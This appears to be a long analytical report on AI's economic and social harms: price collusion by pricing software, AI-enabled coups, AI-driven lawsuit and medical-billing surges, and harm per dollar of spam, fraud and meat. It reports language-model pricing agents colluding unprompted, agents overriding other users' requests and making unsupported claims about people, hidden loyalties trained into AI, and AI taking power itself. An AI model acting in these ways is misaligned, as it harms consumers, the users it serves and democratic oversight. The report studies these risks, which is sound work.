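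The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but stations can also use the data to see what their rivals charge. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

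The researchers had no list of the stations that used algorithmic pricing, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers). About 20 per cent of stations changed abruptly in at least two of these four ways within four weeks, mostly in the summer of 2017.

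Ambitious managers might buy the software and also earn more for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They used this share because head offices often subsidise new technology, and their decisions shouldn't depend on one local manager.

On this basis, adoption raised the average station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale price, by about 15 per cent. Stations with no local competitor saw no such increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and the increase was almost 40 per cent. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated the rise in two-station markets at 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

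Better forecasting alone would have helped stations without rivals too, so the pattern points to weaker competition. The draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. Stations became quicker to follow a rival's price cut but no quicker to follow a price rise. The researchers could not see which software each station used, so they can't say whether separate programs learned to cooperate or a shared supplier linked them. They also know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

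Laboratory results show that separate programs can collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple learning programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, and others in which firms run by language models divided up markets between them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices. The models soon charged more than competitive firms would, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went, and concern about price wars seems to have contributed to these results. These were simulated markets with few sellers, where no new seller could enter and undercut the others.

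Pricing algorithms often compete, too. Clark and Ershov say that theorists have reached no consensus, partly because different combinations of algorithms lead to different results. A firm can also use a program that predicts demand well to find when undercutting would be most profitable. In the German draft, margins did not change where only one of two stations adopted an algorithm, and the highest prices at stations without rivals fell. Shared data can also lower prices. A landlord who overestimates the market leaves flats empty, and would ask for less with better information.

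RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, claims that the data it uses have historically pushed rents down (The Real Deal, 2025). The US Justice Department alleged the opposite in a lawsuit that it settled in November 2025. According to ProPublica, RealPage agreed to stop offering software that recommends rents using private data shared among landlords. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). The company also may no longer train its models on data from active leases (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026).

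Renters have recovered more than the federal government did. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the class settlements that a court approved in the autumn. Other cases continue, and Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents covered by those settlements.

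New York went further and banned landlords from using such software to set residential rents. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge blocked the law for now, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win its argument that the law restricts free speech. The state has asked the court to reconsider.

The federal settlement leaves a large gap because it restricts only private data. It would not have affected the German stations, whose prices are public. Competition law in most countries focuses on communication between firms, and Clark and Ershov conclude that a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no rule, even if prices then rise as they would under a cartel. Software therefore reduces both the legal risk of collusion and the effort it takes.

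### Rulers and the people who obey them

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and told an elite KGB unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament. The plotters had enough weapons, but too few people were willing to use them. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this check. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one leader, the leader would no longer need the consent of the people who do them now. Davidson and colleagues add that someone who controls an AI system's training could give it a hidden loyalty, and that a small group might have much better AI than everyone else. They think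 a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company would be most likely to attempt a coup, even in an established democracy.

The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence. Robots would also have to improve a great deal before a ruler could do without soldiers and prison guards.

A coup plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power with AI cannot easily use people to control it, which makes it easier for the AI to take power itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes a reckless plotter's attempt more dangerous.

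Another objection is that human refusal was never a dependable protection. The Stasi's employees obeyed for forty years, and soldiers have often carried out coups themselves. AI could be a better check if developers train it to refuse unlawful orders, but copies of the same model are likely to respond alike. If twenty officers decide independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, there is only a 12 per cent chance that they all obey. Twenty copies of a model with the same 90 per cent chance could all obey 90 per cent of the time. Whether AI is a better check therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model and who can change it afterwards.

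There is no data on AI-enabled coups to resolve the question, but it is hard to dispute the narrower claim that a ruler who needs fewer people's help has fewer people to persuade.

### Lawsuits and public comments

Courts and public agencies have to deal with whatever people send them. They could usually keep up because writing a lawsuit or a detailed objection took a lot of effort. Filing a US federal lawsuit costs $405, but the bigger obstacle for someone without a lawyer was writing a complaint that met the rules.

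That obstacle has shrunk. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. For almost two decades, about 11 per cent involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year, when there were 41,490 such cases, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports a further 29,323 for 2026 by May.

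The growth is concentrated in cases where most of the work is writing, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and is absent from patent and securities fraud cases, which need long expert preparation. Almost all of it comes from people bringing cases rather than defending them. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

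Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group without it, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Still, the timing, the types of case and the text of the complaints all fit that explanation.

Each case also produces more paperwork. In its first 180 days, a case involving someone without a lawyer now generates 23.3 entries in the court's records, up from 16.9. The figure for cases in which both sides have lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5, presumably because lawyers use AI too. The number of self-represented cases has also nearly doubled, so the total number of entries from them has risen by 158 per cent, and only Congress can add judges to handle the extra work.

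Defendants pay as well. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's finding that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49 per cent in 2025. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), Colbert, who worked for a firm that defends such cases, describes filings that looked more and more professional while remaining legally unsound. Bad writing used to be a quick sign that a complaint might be weak, and AI removes that sign.

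Public comments were vulnerable to fakery before language models. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the US communications regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Bulk comments often repeated the same text, so officials could group them, but AI can make every comment different. An agency can limit the damage by weighing arguments instead of counting comments, but staff or software must still read them all.

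### Medical bills and denials

American hospitals and insurers constantly dispute payments in writing, and both now use AI to do it. AI scribes draft notes from the audio of a doctor's appointment, and those notes determine the billing codes. Fuller notes can justify a more expensive code for the same visit.

How much this raises bills is uncertain. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe at one Californian health system with 867 who did not. The adopters each billed about $3,044 more per year at Medicare rates, and insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. They saw slightly more patients, so part of the money paid for additional care. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a case study of one commercial scribe that found a gain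 of $1,004 a month, about four times as much per year. Holmgren and colleagues' figure is more reliable because their study had a comparison group, though the doctors chose whether to use the scribe.

Insurers say that hospitals are inflating bills. An analysis by the insurers' association Blue Cross Blue Shield, reported in PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, suggests that AI-enabled medical coding may have added more than $2 billion to claims. The American Hospital Association replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients are sicker and that insurers use unproven accusations to cut payments. Both sides have money at stake. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) note in *Policy brief* that busy doctors often leave out real conditions, so a higher bill may be more accurate.

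Insurers have responded with their own software. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying for many of the more expensive visits at one level below the code billed, unless the notes clearly supported the higher code. Dai and colleagues expect such measures to erode the hospitals' gains and leave late adopters worse off.

Suppose an insurer pays two hospitals $100 million each, and one starts using AI software that raises the amount it bills by 5 per cent. To keep its total spending at $200 million, the insurer cuts all its rates by 2.4 per cent. The hospital with AI now gets $102.4 million and the other gets $97.6 million. The second hospital then buys the software too, the insurer cuts rates again, and both are back at $100 million, minus what they pay for the software. Either hospital would lose money by giving up the software alone, because its payments would fall to $97.6 million.

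A similar contest occurs before treatment, when doctors must ask an insurer for approval. The Peterson Health Technology Institute estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30. Participants at its January 2026 workshop described "bot wars", in which automated systems send each other more and more messages. If AI halved the cost of a round but requests took three rounds instead of one, the two sides together would spend 50 per cent more. The institute found that AI may save money for individual organisations but has not reduced costs across the system.

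### Why cheaper arguments may save nothing

Suppose a hospital and an insurer dispute a $1,000 bill, and each side's expected share equals its share of the total effort, as in the contest model used earlier for attackers and defenders. If the hospital writes x pages, the insurer writes y, and a page costs c, the hospital can expect

1,000 × x / (x + y) − c × x

It keeps writing until another page costs as much as it brings in, which happens when 1,000 × y / (x + y)² = c. The insurer does the same, so both write the same number of pages. The condition then becomes c × x = 250, which means each side spends $250 regardless of what a page costs.

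If AI cuts the cost of a page from $50 to $5, each side in a dispute writes fifty pages instead of five. They still expect to split the bill equally, but whoever decides the dispute has to read a hundred pages instead of ten. If both sides stopped at one page, they would get the same result for $5 each, but either could then do better by writing a second. Total spending can even rise, because small disputes become worth starting.

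In the model, only relative effort matters. A good judge also looks at the merits, and a fifty-page filing won't win a case that has no legal basis. The federal figures fit both ideas. Shah and Levy find that cases take about as long as before and end in much the same ways. Judges dismiss 63 per cent of the self-represented cases that finish within 180 days, compared with 60 per cent before.

### Claims that people were owed

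The number of cases has grown while the share that settle has stayed stable, so more people now get a settlement. Settlements in those cases rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Plaintiffs still win outright in less than 1 per cent of cases. Some defendants probably settled weak claims to avoid legal fees, but many of the plaintiffs who settled would previously have had no way to bring a case.

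The benefits do not always go to the poorest people. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million filings, finds a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3 to 16.9 per cent, but concludes that the rise does not closely match the groups least able to afford a lawyer. One plaintiff quoted in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* is a manager at Google who speaks English as a second language and calls AI "a game changer".

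The case for making claims easier to file is strongest in health insurance. Patients and doctors appeal only 12 per cent of denials under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans, and 82 per cent of those appeals succeed. Out of every 100 denials, about 10 are therefore overturned and 88 go unchallenged. People probably appeal the strongest cases first. But even if appeals of the other 88 succeeded only half as often, 36 more patients would get treatment or payment that they were entitled to but missed because of the effort of writing an appeal.

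### Can victims coordinate too?

Easier coordination could also help people overcharged by a cartel or landlord. If 1,000 tenants each lose $50, they lose $50,000 in total, but no tenant will spend a weekend organising the others to recover $50. A joint claim would become worthwhile if an AI agent could find the tenants, compare their leases and prepare the claim for $2 each. Large groups with small individual losses have the most to gain, since they rarely organise today. Regulators could benefit too. Clark and Ershov suggest running pricing algorithms through simulated markets and flagging any that punish a rival's price cut, a test nobody could apply to a human manager.

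However, giving everyone an agent does not make a group act together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent serving all the users. It used 77 scenarios in which people had to share something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order.

The teams did worse than the single agent in all four settings, even when their agents could send each other messages. With the shared computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the single agent. Larger groups had particular trouble. Among agents running GPT-5.6-sol, 82 per cent took some action in groups of four, but only 25 per cent in groups of sixteen. In the shared orders and bookings, agents often overrode other users' requests, and in more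 than half of the Claude teams' attempts at least one agent made an unsupported claim about somebody.

Better rules closed much of the gap between teams and single agents. In the clinic, clear instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent. Adding a lead agent helped every group that shared a computing budget, but making one agent responsible for checkout barely helped with the food orders and bookings. Blocking each order until the agent placing it had read its messages helped more.

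Giving agents the same information is not enough either. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents saw a record of an earlier success, and in all 24 runs they all then chose the same option and left the alternative unused.

The users in these experiments were competing for something scarce. Overcharged tenants mostly want the same thing, so their agents might cooperate better, but the tenants would still have to agree on when to settle and how to divide the money. A few landlords who follow the same software's recommendations don't have to negotiate any of that. A tenants' association with one agent and clear rules would probably do better against them than a thousand tenants who each have their own agent.

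## How much harm does each practice do per dollar it earns?

The harm a practice adds as it grows depends on its growth rate, its current size and its harm per dollar, which is the external harm it causes divided by the revenue it earns. The fastest-growing practice therefore does not necessarily add the most harm. Suppose a livestock industry earns $100 billion a year, causes 50 cents of harm per dollar and grows by 3 per cent. It adds $1.5 billion of harm. A fraud business that earns $1 billion, causes the same harm per dollar and grows by 243 per cent adds only $1.2 billion. If the fraud causes $2 of harm per dollar instead, it adds $4.9 billion, more than three times as much as the livestock industry.

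Gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor guide to how much harm a practice does, because it counts what people pay for and leaves out the harm to everyone else. GDP excludes stolen money, because theft is a transfer, but includes the antivirus subscriptions that households buy to protect themselves. It counts government surveillance at cost, whether the cameras are used to find a lost child or to identify the organisers of a march.

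### Social media and "new bad tasks"

Acemoglu made a rare attempt to put a number on the gap between GDP and welfare for AI. He uses the term "new bad tasks" for new activities that bring in revenue but leave people worse off, such as deepfakes, misleading digital adverts, addictive social media and cyberattacks. In his model, welfare is consumption minus an externality:

W = C − E

A new task that adds $1 to consumption therefore lowers welfare if it does more than $1 of harm to others.

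To estimate the size of the harm, he used an experiment on TikTok and Instagram. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the app. They then asked the students about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. Many students who wanted payment to deactivate only their own account were willing to pay to have everyone's deactivated. When asked why they still used the app, these students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

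Acemoglu took his figures from a 2023 draft, and the researchers later revised them.

| Average for users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone, 2023 draft | $59 | $47 | $53 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave, 2023 draft | $28 | $10 | $19 |
| Payment needed to leave alone, revised | $55 | $47 | $51 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave, revised | $24 | $6 | $15 |

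If the platforms can turn the full $53 into revenue, each $53 comes with a net loss to users of $19, or 36 cents per dollar. That figure subtracts what users get from the app, and the harm before subtracting it is larger. A student who leaves alone is $53 worse off than one who stays, and the one who stays is already $19 worse off than if nobody had the app. The app therefore costs someone left out $72, or $1.36 per dollar of revenue.

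To estimate how much business of this kind there is, Acemoglu adds up the revenues of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok's US business and Twitter, which total $460 billion, or 1.64 per cent of US GDP. Spending on IT security adds at least 0.28 per cent, and he assumes that attackers spend at least a third of that. The total is about 2 per cent. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.36 gives 0.0072, so AI could appear to raise GDP by 2 per cent while reducing welfare by 0.72 per cent. The paper's introduction gives this figure, but a later section misprints it as 0.072 per cent.

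### How well does the calculation hold up?

The experiment is careful, but its main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, all students, with an average age of about 21. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the apps more. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent of those willing to take part would prefer a world without the app, compared with 39 per cent of those who were unwilling.

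Averages also hide a good deal of disagreement. The median TikTok user would pay $10 for everyone to leave the platform, but the median Instagram user would want $10 in compensation if everyone left Instagram. Acemoglu leaves out non-users. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn et al., 2026) reports that including them raises the average amount people would pay to get everyone off TikTok from $24 to $43.

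Bursztyn and colleagues promised a mass deactivation at a university only if they recruited two-thirds of its students. They never recruited that many, so no campus went without the apps. Participants in the Instagram survey gave this a 45 per cent chance of happening on average, so they had some reason to answer seriously. The strongest support for the social media results comes from asking users of map apps the same questions. Those users wanted the map apps to keep existing, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the results for social media.

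The revenue figure is weaker than the experiment. Alphabet supplies two-thirds of the $460 billion, and it earns much of that from adverts on Google Search, which few people wish didn't exist. The totals for Alphabet and Meta also include sales outside the United States, but Acemoglu divides them by US GDP. Leaving out all of Alphabet, including YouTube, cuts the 2 per cent to about 0.9 and the welfare loss to about 0.3 per cent. Most of this revenue also existed before generative AI. Acemoglu uses the industry's current size as a proxy for what AI might add, and describes the numbers as merely suggestive.

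Applying the ratio to cyberattacks is harder to justify. We can't use a student's fear of missing out to estimate the damage from a stolen customer database. Security spending is also a cost that attackers impose on everyone else, so it shouldn't be counted as revenue from a harmful practice.

In a *Marginal Revolution* blog post responding to an earlier draft of the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen objects to the whole comparison. He sees no evidence in the paper that most new AI products will be bad. He doubts that people who use the image generator Midjourney do so because their friends do, while wishing it didn't exist. He thinks they use it because it is fun. He also argues that the largest gains will come from new products, because something nobody could buy before can be worth far more than a small saving on an existing product.

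Acemoglu did leave useful new tasks out of his estimates, he says because they are hard to measure and because the industry is concentrating on automation and online advertising. On his figures, new tasks with a net benefit of 0.72 per cent of GDP would cancel the loss. Cowen's objection therefore succeeds against any claim about new AI products as a group. It is weaker against the estimate for social media, because the researchers asked the users themselves.

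The paper is better known for its forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent in ten years. That forecast is now outdated, because it relied on experiments published in 2023 and assumed that AI could profitably do only 23 per cent of the tasks it was suited to. The paper's calculation for bad tasks doesn't depend on the forecast.

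### Spam

Few practices do more harm per dollar than bulk email. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $100 of harm per dollar earned. An economist's discussion of the paper, *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (Digitopoly, 2012), puts the spammers' benefit at around $300 million, which would lower the harm to about $67 per dollar.

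The true ratio could be higher, because the cost covers only the United States while the revenue is worldwide. Other authors had often cited a cost of $50 billion, but Rao and Reiley preferred the lower figure. An industry that does as much harm per dollar as social media would need to earn about $15 billion to do as much damage as spammers did while earning $200 million.

These are averages, and an extra spam email does much less harm than the average one. The harm consists of the time people lose and the money spent on anti-spam technology, and a company that already runs a filter pays little more when spam rises by a tenth. AI also saves bulk spammers very little, so spam is not the practice that AI will expand most, even though its harm per dollar is very high.

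### Fraud

If the offender's gain doesn't count as a benefit, every dollar a victim loses is a dollar of harm. The harm per dollar earned is then at least $1, and the distress, precautions and lost trust add to that.

Ignoring the offender's gain matters less than it first appears, because profitable fraud attracts more people until the typical operation only just covers its costs. Fraudsters then use up close to a dollar's worth of labour, buildings and software for every dollar they steal, so most of the transfer becomes waste. But some of their spending, such as bribes, is itself a transfer, and a gang with a protected position can keep a real profit.

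Precautions against fraud are expensive too. Acemoglu's lower figure for IT security, $78 billion, is a little more than the $68 billion that Gallup estimates American adults lost to scams in 2025. If all of that spending were a response to fraud, it would add about $1.15 of harm per dollar stolen. The figure includes a lot of spending on protection against spying and sabotage, but it omits the staff who check payments at banks and the hours customers spend proving who they are.

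Nobody has a reliable total for distress or lost trust. A person who loses their retirement savings suffers more than a company that loses the same amount, and some victims also lose what they believed was a relationship. Lost trust is even harder to measure, because its effects include sales and friendships that never happen. A charity can't tell how many people ignored its calls because of scams.

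Cheaper conversations also raise the harm done per dollar stolen. In Herley's model of how a scammer chooses whom to talk to, when each conversation costs the scammer $100, about four people waste their time for each person who pays $1,000. At $1 a conversation, about 64 do. If each of them loses $10 worth of time, the harm from lost time rises from about 4 cents per dollar stolen to 64 cents. This kind of fraud starts to resemble spam, which takes a little time from many people who never send any money.

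### Livestock

Of meat's harms, the climate cost is the easiest to price. In *Calculation of external climate costs for food highlights inadequate pricing*, Pieper, Michalke and Gaugler (2020) estimate it at €2.41 per kilogram for animal products in Germany, excluding dairy. That is 146 per cent of the price conventional farmers received and 71 per cent of the higher price organic farmers received. The climate cost was 91 per cent of the farmers' price for conventional dairy and 6 per cent for organic plant foods.

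Those percentages are based on the price farmers receive. If that is 23 per cent of the shop price, as with American pork, a harm of €1.46 per euro of farm revenue is about 34 cents per euro spent in shops. Both figures are valid, but a comparison between practices has to use prices from the same stage of sale.

The price of carbon matters even more. *Reducing health and climate impacts of the global food system* (2026) contrasts the long-standing US government value of $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide with a more recent mean estimate of $185 (range $44 to $413). If a kilogram of pork causes 10 kilograms of emissions and sells for about $10.90 in American shops, the climate harm per dollar is 5 cents at the government value, 17 cents at the newer mean and 38 cents at the top of the range.

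Pollution and land use add to the harm. *Low-carbon diets can reduce global ecological and health costs* attributes 51 per cent of the external health and ecosystem costs of the world's food to meat. In high-income countries, animal products account for 84 per cent of these costs. These figures show which foods do the most harm, but not how much harm they do per dollar of revenue.

Antibiotic resistance is harder to price. Livestock farming uses more antimicrobials than human medicine, according to *Identifying ways of producing pigs more sustainably*, but the harm depends on which drugs farmers use and whether resistant bacteria reach people. Harm also varies widely between farms, so an average for pork covers a wide range. *Trade-offs in the externalities of pig production are not inevitable* compares 74 British pig systems and finds that those with high land use tend to have a high climate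 impact, and those with worse animal welfare tend to use more antimicrobials. Some farms can therefore do less harm in several ways at once.

Animal suffering can outweigh everything else or count for nothing, depending on a judgement that no experiment can settle. In *Monetizing the Externalities of Animal Agriculture*, Kuruc and McFadden (2021) combine a climate model with a measure of welfare that includes animals. They find large external costs, mainly from harm to the animals rather than the climate. This result assumes that farmed animals' lives are worse than not existing. They find support for this assumption but call it untestable and perhaps controversial. Anyone who thinks a well-kept animal has a life worth living would count each additional one as a benefit rather than a cost.

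Whether cheaper poultry lowers welfare depends heavily on the weight given to a chicken's suffering. With an elasticity of 0.7, it does so once the harm exceeds about $1.43 per dollar of sales. If a chicken sells for $10 and lives for 42 days, its suffering alone reaches that level when each day counts as a loss of 34 cents. At 3 cents a day, the harm from its suffering is only 13 cents per dollar.

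At the same 34 cents a day, a pig that lives for six months and provides $700 worth of pork would suffer $61 of harm, or 9 cents per dollar, far less than for chicken. Even if a day of a pig's life counted five times as much as a day of a chicken's, the figure would be only 44 cents. For someone who cares about animals, chicken therefore does more harm per dollar than pork across a wide range of assumptions about how much a pig's day counts relative to a chicken's, mainly because a dollar's worth of chicken takes many more days of animal life to produce. On climate alone, beef would look worst, because cattle produce methane.

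Asking shoppers what they would pay to improve animals' lives doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond ordinal scales* describes a well-known study in which people offered similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. Taken literally, their answers imply that each bird in the largest group is worth about a hundredth of each bird in the smallest. Surveys that produce answers like these will badly understate the harm in an industry that slaughters billions of chickens.

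### Collusion and mass filing

When competitors coordinate prices, buyers pay an overcharge. If collusion raises the price of petrol from $1.45 to $1.50, drivers lose about 3 cents per dollar of the station's revenue. Nearly all of this is a transfer to the station's owner. If a 1 per cent price rise cuts sales by 0.3 per cent, the net loss from journeys people no longer make is less than a tenth of a cent per dollar. Collusion therefore looks minor when harm is measured by lost output, but much worse to someone who has to drive. It also covers a great deal of revenue, so 3 cents per dollar can add up to a large sum.

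For lawsuits and medical claims, the harm per dollar earned depends on how many of them are justified. A settlement paid on a valid claim isn't harm, because the plaintiff was owed the money. When a claim is baseless, the harm includes the payment, both sides' legal costs and the court's time. The available figures on case outcomes don't separate valid claims from baseless ones well enough to support an estimate.

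### Why surveillance has no credible dollar figure

Harm per dollar can't be calculated directly for government surveillance, because a police force earns no revenue from watching people and the harm has no market price. The nearest substitute for revenue is the force's budget. To estimate the harm, researchers could ask people what they would pay to avoid being watched, but those with the most to fear from the government have good reason not to answer honestly. The harm also depends on what the government does with the information, which may change after an election or coup.

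Dividing harm by the budget would even be misleading. An analyst who reads one person's messages for a year costs $1,825, while a language model can do it for about $6. If the reading does that person $100 of harm, switching to the model raises harm per dollar from 5 cents to about $17, although the person is no worse off. The agency would do far more harm if it spent the same budget reading 300 times as many people's messages, but not if it kept reading the same number.

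Researchers measure other things instead, as Beraja, Kao and colleagues did with facial-recognition contracts and unrest. Other useful measures include the number of people an agency watches, the share of people flagged who turn out to be innocent, and how long the agency keeps the data. These can show that surveillance is growing or that a system makes too many mistakes, but not whether surveillance does more harm than a billion dollars' worth of fraud. That comparison requires judgement, which a made-up figure would only hide.

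### Estimates compared

The confidence column shows how certain each figure is. Some conclusions are more certain than the figures behind them. For example, spam costs other people far more than it earns spammers.

| Practice | Harm per dollar of revenue | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | $1.10–$1.50 | Acemoglu's method applied to each platform in both versions of the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues | Low, as it covers students and assumes revenue equals users' full valuation |
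| Bulk spam | $67–$100 | Rao and Reiley; Digitopoly | Medium as an average, low for an additional email |
| Fraud | At least $1, perhaps $2 or more | Victims' losses plus a rough allowance for security spending | High for the minimum, low for the rest |
| Meat, climate only, farm price | €1.46 per euro, conventional | Pieper and colleagues | Medium for Germany |
| Pork, climate only, shop price | $0.04–$0.38 | Illustrative emissions at the carbon prices in *Reducing health and climate impacts of the global food system* | Low to medium |
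| Chicken, suffering only, shop price | Below zero to well above $1.43 | Illustrative daily values; Kuruc and McFadden on the central assumption | Very low, because it rests on a moral judgement |
| Price collusion | About $0.03, nearly all a transfer | Illustrative petrol prices | Low |
| Mass filing | No estimate | Depends on the share of valid claims | None |
| Surveillance | No credible estimate | Contracts, people watched, errors and effects on protest | None in dollars |

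## How can we predict which practices will gain most?

The six steps below for forecasting a practice's gains cover first the work it involves, then what else limits it, and finally who will try to stop it. Good data are scarce for most of the steps, so each includes a fallback.

### Six steps

1. Split the practice into tasks, from finding a target or buying an input to collecting the money. Company records show this for legal businesses, and court files and insiders' accounts do for illegal ones, though these over-represent operations that police caught or workers escaped from. The list has to cover every stage. In the simulations of *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), fraud agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 64 per cent of private chats, but their success rate across the whole simulated population was only 17 per cent. If there are no records, the nearest legal business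 is a reasonable substitute, such as a sales team for an investment scam.

2. Estimate the replaceable labour share. Accounts and wage surveys give it for farms and shops. For crime, a forecaster can combine staff numbers with prices in illegal markets. An insider told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment website costs a little over $200, so software was a trivial expense for scam compounds even before AI. Headcounts overstate the share when the workers are captives who earn almost nothing. Without any figures, it is better to carry a wide range through the calculation than to pick one number.

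3. Find the binding constraint once that labour is cheap, by asking what would stop the practice from doubling if the labour were free. An input whose price rises while the others get cheaper is probably scarce. Questions on criminal forums are another clue. Sundriyal and colleagues found that posts about laundering attracted 5.9 comments each, the most of any stage of fraud, which they attribute to how complicated laundering is. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from a company that sells cryptocurrency tracing, places the bottleneck for ransomware at the point where criminals turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. But a limit that nobody has reached yet leaves no trace in the data, so it helps to run the forecast both with and without each suspected limit.

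4. Estimate how quantity responds, using the growth formula or the break-even threshold. Economists have measured elasticities for food thousands of times but hardly ever for crime. Illegal prices help less here than in the second step. TRM Labs reports that ready-made ransomware kits sell for $400 to $1,200 and that the number of active ransomware groups rose by 21 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but too much else changed for anyone to calculate an elasticity from that. An elasticity of one is a fair assumption for an agency with a fixed budget, and a range of one to two is a guess for a profitable fraud.

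5. Estimate the opponents' response. Banks publish how much fraud they block, but a new control often looks best in its first year. The National Crime Agency's *National Assessment Centre Fraud assessment 2025* (2026) describes how criminals responded to one-time passcodes by tricking victims into revealing them, and to text-message filters by moving to other messaging services. Defenders may also gain less from AI than attackers do. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) models corporate security teams, counting the time staff spend checking the AI's answers and redoing the tasks it gets wrong, and finds that adopting it loses money in most configurations. A scammer can ignore most of those mistakes. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as calling it an open question whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, so the range should include both outcomes.

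6. Multiply the added quantity by the harm of one more unit, not by the average harm. Where that harm has no credible price, report the quantity itself, such as the number of people watched.

Expert judgement can fill gaps, but it is hard to tell in advance when it is right. In *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*, a group of experts considered ransomware profitable, although earlier academic research had found it not particularly profitable. More recent industry reports supported the experts' view. If experts judge each input separately instead of giving a final ranking, their errors are easier to find later.

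### Five practices compared

The table lists the inputs for each practice on one line. The inputs for pork and surveillance come mostly from cost figures. For fraud, spam and collusion, the inputs for how quantity and opponents respond are assumptions.

| Practice | Replaceable labour share | Fall in unit cost | Response of quantity | Main remaining limit | Share opponents stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
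| Conversation fraud | 30–60% | 15–54% | Elasticity of 1–2 | Cashing out | 0–40% |
| Bulk spam | Most of the sender's own costs | Large, but from almost nothing | 0–25% more emails | Blocking | 0–20% |
| Pork | 1–2% of the shop price, on the farm | 1–13% of the shop price, including feed and retailing | Elasticity of 0.69–0.97 | Appetite for pork | None |
| Message surveillance | Nearly all the cost of reading | 96–99% | Fixed budget | Access to messages | All or nothing |
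| Price collusion | Little labour, mainly the cost of coordinating | Nearly all of that | Adoption rises from 20% to 30–60% of sellers | Every rival has to adopt | 0–50% |

Collusion doesn't fit the growth formula because it depends on whether all the rivals in a market use pricing software. If 20 per cent of petrol stations use it and each station adopts it independently, both stations will have it in 4 per cent of two-station markets. If adoption triples to 60 per cent, that share rises ninefold, to 36 per cent.

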